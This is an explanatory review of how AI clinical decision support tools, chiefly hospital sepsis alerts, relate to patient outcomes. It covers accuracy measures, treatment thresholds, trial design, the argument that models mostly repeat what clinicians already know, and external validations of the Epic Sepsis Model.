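# AI clinical decision support and patient outcomes: what the studies show and why benefit has been hard to find

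## How a computer's advice could make a patient healthier

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient at the time of a decision. For example, it may warn a doctor who orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy. Newer tools use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, mark a suspicious area on a scan, or comment in ordinary language on a doctor's notes. Most of these tools need electronic health records, which fewer than 10% of US hospitals had in 2008. By 2015, after a 2009 law offered financial incentives, 75% had at least a basic system (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*).

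Hospitals install these tools in the hope that patients will live longer or recover better. For that to happen, the software must be accurate, but other steps must follow. A sepsis alert on a hospital ward is a good example of these steps, because sepsis is common, dangerous and treatable.

### A sepsis alert on a ward

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year worldwide, according to the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026).

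Suppose a 70-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery. At two in the morning, a nurse records a faster pulse, a slight fever and quicker breathing. None of these is alarming alone. Software in the hospital's record system combines them with her age and blood results to estimate her risk of sepsis. The risk exceeds the hospital's cut-off, so an alert appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse calls the doctor on duty, who examines the patient, takes blood cultures (samples in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria) and starts antibiotics at half past two instead of after the morning round. If she has sepsis, and if treating it hours earlier makes a difference, she may avoid shock or death.

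Hospitals want such alerts because guidelines set time limits for treatment. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients and give antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognition to those with septic shock or probable sepsis. Where sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion if the concern persists. Both time limits run from the moment somebody recognises or suspects the illness, so an alert speeds treatment mainly by making that happen sooner. The guidelines rate the evidence for both limits as very low in certainty, so it is unclear how much even a perfect alert would help the patient.

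### Rules, predictions, image readers and language models

The oldest tools apply fixed rules that people wrote. Allergy warnings work this way, and so do the scores that the sepsis panel prefers for screening. In one of these, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a nurse or a computer adds up points for abnormal pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other signs. The same measurements always give the same score, and anyone can check the sum.

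A machine-learned prediction comes from the records of many past patients rather than from such a rule book. An algorithm fits a formula that links the patients' data to what happened to them. The formula estimates a new patient's risk, and the hospital chooses how high that risk must be to set off an alert. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) counts a tool as AI if its output depends on a model derived from data, which excludes fixed equations and guideline reminders. Many products combine AI with other software, and a trial of such a product tests the two together.

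Image readers are learned models that mark or classify what is shown in a picture, such as a mammogram, a photograph of the retina or a close-up of a mole. Unlike the ward alert, they can help with a judgement that the clinician often cannot make without specialist training.

Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can read notes and write advice in plain language, are the newest kind of decision support. One may read a doctor's note during a visit and suggest a test that the recorded symptoms call for but the doctor has not ordered. Others answer questions that a clinician types in. Their output is usually a comment rather than a number, so someone has to judge whether each comment was right and worth making.

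Clinicians now use AI widely, though often for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of doctors reported using AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, Handler (2026) describes hospital AI systems that already flag patients at risk of deterioration and help radiologists read mammograms. According to a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 76.5% of them through its radiology panel. There are far fewer randomised trials of such devices'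 effect on patients.

### Six links between an output and a benefit

For the woman on the ward to gain from the software, six things have to go right.

1. The output is correct. She does have sepsis, and her score crosses the cut-off.
2. The output is new to the clinician. Nobody has yet suspected what the alert shows.
3. It comes in time, while treatment can still make a difference.
4. Somebody notices it among the night's other alerts and tasks.
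5. It changes what the clinician does.
6. The changed action helps the patient.

A single failure would leave her no better off than she would have been without the software. If the nurse had already called the doctor because she looked grey and confused, a correct alert five minutes later would change nothing. If the alert came early but went to a screen nobody was watching, the antibiotics would still start in the morning. If the doctor read the alert, disagreed and went back to another patient, her treatment would stay the same even though the alert was correct.

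Sometimes a tool fails to change what clinicians do because of how it was designed. Clinicians never use the vast majority of published prediction models. One reason, according to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, is that many are not tied to a specific decision. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient has a high risk of dying within a year may have nothing to do differently that day.

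A test that is 99% accurate may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists, as *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out. Outside hospital, the benefit also depends on the patient. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the route from medical research to better health as a "leaky pipe" of seven steps. In the last two, the patient has to accept the treatment and then keep to it.

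Enrico Coiera, a health informatics researcher, has put the idea into the terms of decision theory. Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, follows a system's effect through five steps: a user interacts with it, receives information, changes a decision, alters the care, and so changes the outcome. To each result he assigns a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a person prefers it, and multiplies the utility by the probability of getting there. The value of a piece of information is then a difference:

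value of information = expected utility of acting with it − expected utility of carrying on without it

If a clinician would do the same thing with or without a piece of information, its value is zero, however accurate it is. Its value can also be negative, for example if a test carries a risk and leads to no useful action.

Coiera gives an example in which most of the loss happens between the decision and the change in care. The system sent cardiac rehabilitation teams reports on the quality of their own care, which is not strictly decision support because the reports covered groups of patients. Of 1,000 quality indicators that teams looked at, 614 showed a problem. The teams picked 379 of these for action and completed the action on 31, and no patient outcome changed. The expected utility was 0.55 when the information arrived, 0.34 at the decision and 0.028 at the change in care. The reports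 were useful and the teams mostly chose sensibly, but they lacked the means to carry out their decisions. Coiera concludes that a better reporting tool would not have changed the result, but that more staff and leadership might have.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Researchers use standard terms to describe whether an output is correct. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

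| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alerts on this ward would therefore be false, even though the sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

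PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 8 of them along with 99 patients who don't have it, and the PPV drops to about 7%. In a unit where 200 in 1,000 have sepsis, it rises to 67%.

All three measures depend on the cut-off. Lowering it catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead describes the score across every possible cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible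 pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A developer can report this figure without choosing a cut-off, but a ward must choose one to use the tool.

None of these measures goes beyond the first link. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* points out that, for AI that reads images, performance metrics describe how well a model separates cases within a dataset but don't show whether its predictions influence what clinicians do. In the invented ward, suppose that doctors have already ordered cultures or antibiotics for 24 of the 40 patients whom the tool flags correctly. The other 16 alerts are new, but four come too late to matter and staff overlook three. Doctors act on six of the remaining nine. Most of these six patients would have recovered anyway or are too ill for an earlier dose to save them, and one is better off. The ward has had 135 alerts,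 and one patient has benefited. If doctors had already suspected sepsis in all 40, the alerts would have helped no one, but the tool's sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC would be the same.

Some of the 95 false alerts will also prompt antibiotics for patients who do not need them. The sepsis panel suggests holding antibiotics back, with close monitoring, when infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock. Any benefit to the one patient has to outweigh the harm from unneeded antibiotics and the staff time the alerts take up.

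### Measures of care and measures of health

A study of this ward could count the six patients who got antibiotics sooner or the one who was better off. The first number is a process outcome, a measure of the care clinicians give, such as a diagnosis made or a test ordered. The second is a patient outcome, a measure of what happens to the patient, such as death, complications or recovery. Blood pressure and blood sugar are somewhere between the two, since patients do not feel them but they predict later illness.

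Researchers often choose process outcomes because they are more frequent than patient outcomes and appear within hours or days. Kwan and colleagues focused on them in their review because the immediate purpose of decision support is to change what clinicians do, but noted that the effect on patients depends on how strongly the process is linked to health. The link is strong for a vaccine of proven worth but may be weak for an extra blood test.

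*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* sets out when researchers can measure changes in care instead of changes in health. The test has to identify patients who are eligible for different treatment, the treatment has to work, and the researchers have to specify beforehand which changes they expect to help, instead of counting every change. A rise in antibiotic prescriptions after a hospital installs a sepsis alert fails the last condition, because it includes prescriptions for patients who did not need the drugs as well as for those who did.

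In screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, software that reads images in a clinic may increase the number of people screened and the number who test positive. These counts don't show whether patients became healthier. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* argues that a trial should also measure whether those people had a confirmatory examination, began treatment if they needed it and stayed in care. On this view, the fair comparison is between the whole pathway with AI and the whole pathway without it, which is much more informative than comparing the software's accuracy with a doctor's.

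### Why trials often randomise wards or clinicians

Researchers could test whether an alert helps by randomly deciding, for each patient, whether to show it. But the same nurses and doctors look after both groups. After some weeks of alerts, a nurse may watch all her patients more closely, so the comparison group also gets better care and the trial understates the effect. Some of what comes with an alert also cannot be switched on for only half the patients. The sepsis panel, for example, suggests a "sepsis huddle", in which a team gathers at the bedside after a positive screen, and a ward cannot have such a team for some patients and not others.

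Many researchers therefore run cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as wards, clinics or clinicians, to have the tool or not. Of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues collected, 113 assigned clinicians or groups of clinicians, as did five of the six randomised trials in the review by Jain and colleagues.

The price is statistical. Patients on one ward share staff, habits and often a type of illness, so their results resemble one another, and each additional patient from that ward adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

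design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that is due to differences between groups. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so a trial of 12,000 patients gives about as much information as an individually randomised trial of 4,000. Researchers who ignore the clustering will think their estimate is more precise than it is. Kwan and colleagues found this mistake in 18 of the 113 clustered trials.

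## The argument that AI tells clinicians what they already know

Even a large trial is likely to find no benefit if the software mostly flags patients whom doctors and nurses are already treating. Some researchers suspect that this is usually the case. They argue that clinicians examine patients, talk to them and see them change from hour to hour, and when they become worried, they order tests, repeat measurements and start drugs. Software learns from the record of those actions, so it gives its highest scores to patients clinicians are already worried about. A patient whom everyone has overlooked leaves few traces in the record, so the software has little data to work with. In their view, its accuracy therefore comes mostly from cases in which clinicians didn't need its help. Even when the software does add information, it seldom changes the treatment, because clinicians treat dangerous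 illnesses on modest suspicion anyway.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors rarely wait until they are certain. They treat once the disease is likely enough that treatment should do more good than harm, and the probability at which this happens is the treatment threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to calculate such probabilities in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In the version that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give in *The threshold model revisited*, B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H is the harm of treating one who does not, and p is the probability of disease. Treating brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when

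p = H / (H + B)

and above that probability the doctor should treat.

Suppose treating a patient with sepsis does nine times as much good as an unneeded course of antibiotics does harm. With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis will treat, with an expected gain of 0.30 × 9 − 0.70 × 1 = 2.0 units. If software then raises the estimate to 45%, the expected gain rises to 3.5, but the patient gets the same antibiotics at the same time, so the prediction has no value even if it is correct. A smaller shift can matter if it crosses the threshold. If the doctor's estimate is 6%, the patient goes untreated, but if the software raises it to 14%, the doctor treats, with an expected gain of 0.40 units. A shift from 14% down to 6% is worth just as much, because it spares the patient a treatment that would be expected to do more harm than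 good.

Doctors can also order a test before deciding whether to treat, so Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide. A prediction can therefore be useful by moving the probability into the range where a blood test is worthwhile, but one that leaves the probability in the same range doesn't change what the doctor should do.

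*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the better a treatment is, the lower the threshold for giving it. Its example is a preventive drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the two events are equally bad, the drug breaks even for someone whose heart attack risk is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug halved the risk, it would break even at 2%. This helps the argument because doctors should start a very effective treatment on slight suspicion, which leaves fewer suspected but untreated patients for software to find.

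However, the threshold varies. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that weighing harm against benefit is subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. If a cautious prescriber has a threshold of 40%, the move from 30% to 45% does lead to treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that the thresholds doctors use in practice often differ from the calculated ones. So a prediction that confirms a suspicion can still be useful, unless the clinician was already going to act on that suspicion.

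### Four new alerts in 120

The benefit of alerts depends on how many of the flagged patients clinicians have already recognised. In a hypothetical hospital, 40 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 24 of the 40 and wrongly flags 96 of the other 960. If staff are already treating 20 of the 24, only 4 of the 120 alerts are both correct and new. If earlier treatment saves one in 25 of these newly identified patients, the software averts 4 × 1/25 = 0.16 deaths per 1,000 patients, or one per 6,250.

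The result changes a great deal with the number already on treatment:

| Flagged sepsis patients already on treatment | New correct alerts | Deaths averted per 1,000 patients | Alerts for each death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 24 | 0.96 | 125 |
| 10 of 24 | 14 | 0.56 | 214 |
| 20 of 24 | 4 | 0.16 | 750 |
| 23 of 24 | 1 | 0.04 | 3,000 |

A more accurate model helps only if it catches more of the patients whom staff have missed. Raising the sensitivity to 80% would add eight correct alerts, but if staff were already treating seven of those eight patients, the number of alerts for patients they had missed would rise only from four to five.

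The other 116 alerts also take up time. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) describes how clinicians who get a high-risk flag often have to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even when they have already reached a clear assessment. At three minutes each, those alerts would take nearly six hours.

The figure of 20 in 24 is an assumption. Replacing it with a measured figure requires comparing alert times with clinicians' own orders, as researchers have done for the sepsis model sold by Epic, a US maker of hospital record systems. Researchers have also tested how well doctors recognise sepsis unaided. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) asked 59 senior emergency doctors to rate each critically ill patient's likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. Across 2,484 encounters,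 the doctors' ratings 15 minutes after the patient arrived had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learned model using the data available at that point and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores. Waiting until 60 minutes made no meaningful difference.

This result challenges the assumption that software must beat a doctor's impression. *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, a post on the emergency medicine blog First10EM, also argues against that assumption, with a warning about its author's bias. But the study took place in one emergency department, where a senior doctor was already at the bedside of a very ill patient. On a ward at night, hours may pass before a doctor sees someone. The study also measured accuracy against the diagnosis at discharge, which the first doctor's suspicion may have influenced. A model that is less accurate than doctors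 overall could still catch some of the patients they miss.

### Predicting death from a hospital bill

The argument also depends on where a model's accuracy comes from. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a very large scale. It distinguishes clinician-initiated data, which record what a clinician decided to do, from data that record the state of the patient's body. An order for an unusual blood test is clinician-initiated, but the result is not. The order alone can be very informative. For example, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely, on average, to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour, because doctors who order blood tests in the middle of the night usually have a reason to worry.

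The researchers asked how well a model could predict what happens to patients from little more than a record of what clinicians had done. They used US hospital billing charges, which list tests, drugs and procedures but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. One heart attack patient's first-day charges include an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, a blood thinner and a bed with heart monitoring. A clinician could guess the diagnosis from that list.

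The data covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The team built models from three sets of information. The first set contained demographic details such as age and type of insurance, the second added facts about the admission, such as whether it was an emergency, and the third added the first day's charges. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. The team compared them with the best published models, which Rajkomar and colleagues had built from the complete records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

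| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The models built on charges came fairly close with far less information. They used an average of 120 items per patient, against 217,000 in the complete records, according to *Behind the paper*, the team's own commentary. They were also at a disadvantage because the data did not show the hour of admission, so for a patient who arrived at 11.30 at night the first day was half an hour long.

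In a further test, the researchers compared two models on patients with heart attacks, one trained on all admissions and the other only on heart attacks. The specialised model predicted outcomes better. The researchers' explanation is that doctors follow a standard course of care once they have made a diagnosis, so departures from it are informative. A general model has to infer the doctors' thinking from their orders, and the same order can mean different things in different illnesses.

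Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a high AUROC is not evidence that a model gives clinicians new information. A model may learn that patients who have a troponin test are more likely to be having a heart attack, which the doctor who ordered the test already suspected. They suggest that this may help explain why better models have made so little difference to care. They want developers to beat the scores in the table and show that the improvement comes from the patient's physiology. They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor who suspects a grave illness, orders a test, gets a normal result and rules the illness out. The model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor investigates further to find out why, the model has caused extra care without providing any new fact about the patient.

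### What the billing study leaves open

The gap between the two columns is substantial. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 wrongly ranks 11 of every 100 pairs made up of a patient who died and one who survived. A model with an AUROC of 0.95 wrongly ranks 5, so the complete-record models made less than half as many errors. The comparison is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, because developers trained the complete-record models on different patients and fitted them closely to the two hospitals involved.

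Not everything in the billing data reflects a clinician's suspicion. Models that used only demographic and admission details already captured most of the predictive signal, and some of those details, such as age, don't depend on what a clinician suspects. Two models can also be similarly accurate without working the same way, so those built on complete records may have relied on orders, blood pressures or both.

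The study's main limitation is that nobody asked the doctors to estimate their patients' risk. A doctor who orders a troponin test suspects a problem but may not have a good estimate of the patient's chance of dying, and a model trained on millions of such orders might estimate it better. The study shows that clinicians' actions can be used to predict outcomes fairly well, but billing data cannot show whether a clinician would have treated a patient differently after seeing the prediction.

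Clinicians' suspicions can also enter a sepsis model through the definition of the disease. According to Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, current criteria for sepsis in children require a suspected or confirmed infection, and in practice researchers treat an order for a microbiological test as the sign of suspicion. A model trained on such labels partly learns to predict what a doctor will order. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a systematic review of methods for recognising sepsis in children, found a high risk of bias in all six diagnostic studies it assessed with a standard checklist. Recurring reasons included definitions that depended on treatment or on a clinician's classification.

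Researchers can measure how much a model depends on doctors' decisions to order tests when they suspect a problem. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists such orders as a source of bias and uses control analyses to estimate how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions.

### Patients whom doctors overlook

The most direct reply to this argument is that clinicians miss high-risk patients whom a model can identify. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict which patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery, and used the remaining third to look for doctors' mistakes. Doctors tested many low-risk patients, who gained little. They also left many high-risk patients untested,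 and over the next thirty days these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above those at which guidelines recommend testing. A third of those events were fatal. Many of these untested patients had not had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors order on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, so doctors are unlikely to have seen the danger and decided against treatment.

Their best evidence comes from comparing emergency shifts. Doctors order more tests on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose which shift they arrive on. High-risk patients who came during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32%. Patients as a whole did not do significantly better on those shifts. So doctors misjudged a group of patients whom more testing would have helped.

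The same study also shows that doctors had reassuring information the model lacked. Among patients who had an ECG, adding the recording to the model lowered the predicted risk for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. An alert based on the original model would therefore have overstated the danger to these patients, although the outcomes show that some untested patients were in real danger. No doctor used the model in the study, so it shows that there is room for a tool to help but not that one would.

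### Attention and shared concern

A tool may also help without giving busy clinicians new information, by reminding them of something at the right moment. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used a machine-learned sepsis alert called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. The clinicians called it a "second pair of eyes" that brought patients to their attention, prompted time-sensitive actions and helped them decide whom to see next in the emergency department. A doctor with twelve patients may know that one of them is at risk and still see the others first. In that case, an alert can prompt the doctor to act sooner without changing their estimate of the risk.

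These are the views of 20 people at one hospital that had taken to the system unusually well, and they are not evidence that patients did better. According to the interviews, the designers followed clinicians' advice and delayed alerts until there was a measurable sign of organ dysfunction, because doctors tend to reject warnings they cannot check at the bedside. The delay probably made doctors trust the alerts more, but it also gave them more time to notice the illness first. Earlier alerts would be more likely to give doctors new information, but doctors may be less likely to believe them.

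One clinician may also know something that another doesn't. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, built a warning system called CONCERN from the same kind of clue that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues regard as a weakness. A worried nurse measures vital signs more often than the rules require, does so at unusual hours, adds comments or withholds a scheduled drug. Other staff rarely look at these entries. CONCERN turns the pattern into a green, yellow or red score that the whole team can see, so a doctor might learn something the nurse already knows.

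In records from two US medical centres, a red CONCERN score gave as strong a warning 48 hours before an event as a high score on the National Early Warning Score or a similar scale gave 6 hours before. Part of that lead may be circular, because the events included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which staff arrange because they are worried. A warning that makes a doctor listen to the nurse sooner could still matter to the patient, so the same group tested the system in a randomised trial.

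### Signals that people cannot see

The argument is weakest for models that analyze measurements of the body, such as ECGs. Doctors look at an ECG for irregular rhythms and signs of a heart attack. Models trained on very large numbers of recordings can also detect a weak heart muscle in people without symptoms, from patterns that humans cannot see, according to the review *The Emerging Role of Artificial Intelligence in Heart Failure*. One such model, EchoNext, was trained on more than a million ECGs, each paired with an ultrasound of the patient's heart. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that EchoNext had an AUROC of 0.852 for structural heart disease, such as faulty valves, at the hospitals where it was developed. EchoNext was better than cardiologists at finding such disease from an ECG.

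A doctor's suspicion cannot explain the whole result, because cardiologists looking at the same ECG recording did worse than the model. It may explain part of it, since the model was trained on patients for whom someone had ordered a scan. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of these ECG models, reports that trials in ordinary care have found more disease at an early stage, but no reduction in deaths or in hospital stays for heart failure, and no increase in the number of patients starting the recommended drugs. These models give clinicians new information, so if redundancy were the only reason benefit is hard to find, they should have improved patient outcomes.

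How much a tool adds also depends on who is using it. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, a systematic review of acute neurological care, found that such models reassured clinicians about their own judgement and gave less experienced ones guidance. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* found that doctors and nurses who treat sepsis valued predictions when, for instance, the data were diffuse and it was hard to foresee what they would need to do. Even if a tool adds little for skilled clinicians with clear cases, it may add more for a junior doctor with an unclear one.

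### Four explanations for the missing benefit

Trials of AI tools often show no advantage. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the tools that went through clinical trials were no better than standard care. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not, often for unclear reasons. One of four explanations for such results is that the tools tell clinicians what they already know.

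Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues put forward the explanation that AI tells clinicians what they already know. It has some support from *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis that linked sepsis alerts to lower mortality overall but found less benefit in intensive care than in emergency departments and on general wards. The reviewers suggest this is because intensive care units already monitor patients closely, and a tool that repeats what staff know should help least there. But the analysis also linked alerts to fewer deaths in settings with less monitoring, which is evidence against the strong form of the argument, that AI tells clinicians only what they already know.

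Others think that the advice is good but clinicians do not act on it. F. Perry Wilson, a physician and researcher at Yale, compares accurate models to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Sokol and colleagues blame the design of the tools, which give doctors a conclusion that competes with their own judgement instead of helping them to reason. Clinicians certainly ignore many alerts, responding to only 6–45% of them with most systems, according to Henry and colleagues. In a survey of 180 nurses and 107 other providers about 362 sepsis alerts, summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said that an alert had led them to change the patient's care.

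Such figures fit the redundancy explanation equally well, because a doctor who has already given antibiotics has no reason to respond. Redundant alerts can also make clinicians distrust a tool. The clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed had distrusted an older sepsis alert partly because it kept flagging patients whose diagnosis was already clear. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, staff in a heart-surgery intensive care unit, one of whom said "I'd have to see it out-think me," wanted any new tool to go beyond what the team already knew.

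Another view is that the tools do help but the studies cannot show it. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* calls for trials with enough patients and longer follow-up before hospitals adopt AI for ECGs. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learned sepsis alerts had measured their effect on care or patients. If 2% of the invented hospital's patients die without the software, a trial would need about 12 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting 0.16 fewer deaths per 1,000. If all 24 correct alerts told clinicians something new, the trial would need about 330,000 in each group. Redundant alerts therefore reduce the benefit and increase the number of patients needed to detect it.

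The remaining explanation is that models perform worse outside the places where they were developed. *When Fever Hides Fire* warns that accuracy may not hold up in hospitals with different patients, record systems and ways of documenting care. This problem is also linked to redundancy. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that disease works in much the same way everywhere but doctors' habits differ, so a model that has learned from one hospital's orders needs retraining at another.

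Each explanation leads one to expect something different:

| Explanation | What studies should find if it is the main reason |
|---|---|
| The alerts are not new | Most correct alerts come after a clinician has ordered cultures or antibiotics |
| Clinicians ignore good advice | Correct alerts come first, but treatment starts no sooner |
| Trials are too weak | Care improves, and very large trials or pooled results show small gains in health |
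| Models do not travel | Accuracy falls at new hospitals, and patients benefit mainly where it holds up |

Telling the first two apart requires the time of each alert and the time of clinician recognition, neither of which is included in an AUROC. Clinician recognition is the first sign in the record, such as a culture or antibiotic order, that a clinician already suspects the disease.

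## Accuracy studies of hospital sepsis alerts

Several teams have compared when the Epic Sepsis Model sends an alert with when clinicians recognise sepsis. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to company figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

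### Version 1 at Michigan and elsewhere

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient, such as a blood result or a drug, by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. It flagged patients in 18% of stays, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

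In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap in accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict clinicians' own actions. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

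The Michigan figures also give a rough measure of how often alerts would have been redundant. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and 660 of the 843 (78%) had received timely antibiotics. Their doctors had acted without the software, because the study excluded stays in which staff could have received an alert. That share is close to the 20 in 24 assumed for the hypothetical hospital. In all, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 38 for each of the 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

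Tests elsewhere found that version 1 often warned too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Among the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis by six hours or less. At the five hospitals studied by Schertz and colleagues (design summarised in the PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*), clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached its higher, more accurate cut-offs, according to EHRIntelligence.

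### Moving the cut-off time earlier

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had already acted. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before a chosen cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier in two steps.

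| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

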